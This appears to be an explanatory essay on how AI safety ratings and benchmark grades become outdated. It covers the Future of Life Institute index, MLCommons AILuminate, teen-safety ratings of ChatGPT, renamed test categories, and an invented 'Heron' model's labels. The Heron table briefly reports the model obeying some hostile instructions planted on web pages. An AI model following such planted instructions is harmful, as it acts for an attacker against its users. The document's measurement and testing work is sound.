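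Some companies' results come from several versions of a model. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute used Grok 4.1 for tests of dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for protection against harmful fine-tuning, and Grok 4.3 for standard safety benchmarks. Google's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies partly on a risk report about Gemini 3 Pro. The index notes whether each company released the version it had tested, but the institute has to rely on what the companies report.

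Most of the grade covers matters other than the model, such as governance, whistleblowing and safety research. Only two of the six areas rely heavily on results for a named model. Because the overall score is the average of the six, a new OpenAI model that lost a full grade point in each of those two areas would lower the company's score only from 2.28 to 1.95, or from C to C−. The index is a reasonable guide to how a company manages risk, but not to which of two versions of a model a customer should choose.

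Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI got a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute used GPT-5, and a C in the summer 2026 edition, for which it used GPT-5.5. By then the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel, so the lower grade doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less safe than GPT-5.

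### AILuminate grades

MLCommons has the strictest definition of what it is grading. A "system under test" includes the model, filters, system prompt and settings such as temperature, and changing any of these in a way that affects the answers creates a different system. This is the right rule, but MLCommons tests systems from the outside. If a provider edits a prompt without disclosing it, MLCommons may not know that its grade applies only to the earlier system.

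The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of harm. A system rated "Excellent" gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 of the 12,000. The lower grades depend on how a system compares with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. "Good" covers anything from half to one and a half times the reference's rate of harmful answers, so an update could almost triple a system's rate without changing its grade.

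A relative grade can also become outdated even when the graded system hasn't changed. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 0.9% of prompts and the reference gives them to 2%. The ratio is 0.45, which is graded "Very Good". If a later version of the benchmark uses a safer reference with a rate of 0.8%, the ratio becomes 1.1 and the same system is only "Good".

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only within the same benchmark version and language. They also require anyone quoting a grade to give the date they retrieved it. The test date would be much more useful, because someone who looks up an old grade today will print today's date beside it, which can mislead readers.

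Published grades also leave out some systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. A missing grade may therefore be the provider's choice.

Prompts also become outdated. MLCommons (2026) warns that a benchmark designed for last year's models can stop revealing real risks but still produce grades.

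### A consumer rating of ChatGPT

In October 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and described it as a collection of models that included GPT-5. The rating page, *ChatGPT* (2025), still showed that date and rating in June 2026, when ChatGPT's everyday model was GPT-5.5 Instant.

Naming the product makes sense for parents, who can't choose a snapshot. Several of the faults also weren't in the model. For example, alerts to parents about self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late.

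OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to test the product before and after the launch, and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" in October. The product still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had got worse. Testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

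Testing before and after the launch is better evidence of a decline than the change in rating from "High" to "Unacceptable", which could partly reflect a change in method. The institute also doesn't average its findings, so a severe harm that occurs often enough determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere.

OpenAI objected that the testing did not reflect how its protections for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). In OpenAI's August tests of difficult conversations with teenagers, 98.7% of Sol's answers about self-harm met the company's rules. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can give an acceptable answer while a separate alert system fails to notify a parent. But alert failures don't explain the whole disagreement, since the institute also criticised ChatGPT's replies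 to young people in crisis.

The institute notes any changes a company makes before publication but has no stated rule for changes made afterwards. If OpenAI fixed the alerts the following week, parents could not tell from the rating whether anyone had checked the fix.

### When categories change

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped. It also renamed the "violence" test "gore" without changing what it measured.

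Merging two test categories can change a score even if every answer stays the same. Suppose a model passes 90% of 50 hate prompts and 98% of 150 harassment prompts. Its score on the combined test is (45 + 147)/200, or 96%, so its handling of hate appears to have improved by six points. This may partly explain why two older models' hate scores rose so sharply between OpenAI's May and August cards. OpenAI still forecast harassment separately in July when it estimated violations in real use, so a single card used two sets of categories.

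The new name can also mislead. Someone looking for "violence" in the August results will find "violent illicit behavior", which is about help with violent wrongdoing. Sol scored 0.959 on that test and 0.765 on gore. Comparing an old violence score with the 0.959 would falsely suggest a large improvement.

Dropping tests also affects total scores. OpenAI retired two of its simulated networks before August because they were too easy for recent models. Luna passed 8 of the remaining 13, or 61.5%. If it would also have passed the two retired ones, its score on the old set would have been 10 out of 15, or 66.7%.

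Whole categories can disappear from a scorecard. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion, the category that had given GPT-4o its Medium rating. Later models have no persuasion rating to compare with GPT-4o's, but that doesn't mean they are less persuasive.

A developer can prevent most of these mistakes by publishing a short table whenever its categories change. The table needs to show the old and new names, whether the prompts changed, and one older model's score on both versions.

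### A label that changes with the model

A useful label identifies the system, separates new results from carried-over ones, and states what would invalidate it. The table shows four labels for Heron, an invented model family. Its developer sets the High threshold at 54% on a biology test and allows a ten-point margin for measurement error and better prompting, so it rates a model below High only if the model scores under 44%.

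| Field | Heron Large at launch | Heron Small | Large after a prompt change | Large with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | heron-large-0302 | heron-small-0504 | heron-large-0302 | heron-large-0302 |
| Configuration | Prompt 1, filters 1, no tools | Prompt 1, filters 1, no tools | Prompt 2, filters 1, no tools | Prompt 2, filters 1, browser |
| Applies from | 2 March | 4 May | 2 June | 1 September |
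| Test dates | 16–27 February | 20–24 April | 10–11 June | 17–28 August |
| Results run | Biology 41%; refusals 98%; filters block 96% of attacks | Short biology test 15 points below Large; refusals 95%; filters block 91% | Refusals 93%; filters block 96% | Biology 46%; filters block 94%; obeyed 3 of 500 hostile instructions on web pages |
| Results carried over, and why | None | Full biology test: Large is stronger and has enough margin | Biology: same weights, and the test doesn't use the system prompt | Refusals in ordinary chat: same weights and prompt, and a sample gave the same rate |
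| Biology rating | Below High, tested | Below High, inherited | Below High, inherited | High, as a precaution |
| Ends if | Weights, prompt, filters or tools change; attack results lapse after six months | Same, or if Large's biology score proves wrong | Same as at launch | Same as at launch |

The developer distils a smaller variant, Heron Small, from Heron Large and uses Large's biology result as an upper limit for Small. It reruns the refusal and filter tests, and Small scores lower on both. If the whole family had shared one label, Small's users would have seen Large's refusal score of 98%.

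On 2 June an engineer edits the system prompt to make Heron sound warmer and doesn't record the change. A routine check raises an alarm on 9 June. The developer finds the edit, tests the new configuration and learns that refusals have fallen to 93%.

The launch label ends on 2 June, when the system changed, although nobody noticed until 9 June. The new results also apply from 2 June, because the configuration did not change again that week. Small uses the same prompt, so its refusal score lapses on 2 June too, even though nobody meant to change Small. An outside tester who couldn't find the edit would have to give the date of the last normal check and treat everything after it as uncertain.

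In September the developer gives Large a browser. Its biology score rises to 46%, which is still below the threshold, but by less than the ten-point allowance. The developer therefore rates Large High as a precaution and adds stronger safeguards. Small has no browser, so its rating still holds. If Small gets one later, it can't inherit a rating below High from Large and will need its own full biology test.

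### Expiry by date or by event

Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure triggers, like most of the conditions on the Heron labels, depend on events, which is usually more accurate than using a fixed date. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so a rating issued in early May and valid for six months would have stayed in force through all three changes. But there is little reason to repeat a simple refusal test on a downloaded model whose files and settings haven't changed.

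A safety label can look valid for months after an unrecorded change to the system. Test results on attacks and dangerous capabilities also become outdated, even if the system stays the same.

Expiry dates work well alongside rules that invalidate results when the system changes. A change can invalidate any result that depended on the changed part, while an expiry date limits how long anyone relies on tests of attacks and dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice similarly combines event triggers with six-monthly reports. Six months seems reasonable for attack tests, though nobody has good evidence for an exact figure. Outside raters need expiry dates more than developers do, because they rarely see what has changed.

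A good rating should lapse on its expiry date. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that Common Sense Media had rated Claude "minimal risk". That was almost two years before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so the rating should have lapsed by then. A bad rating should stay in place after its expiry date, because a company could otherwise get rid of it by waiting. The rater can mark it as out of date and remove it only after a new test.
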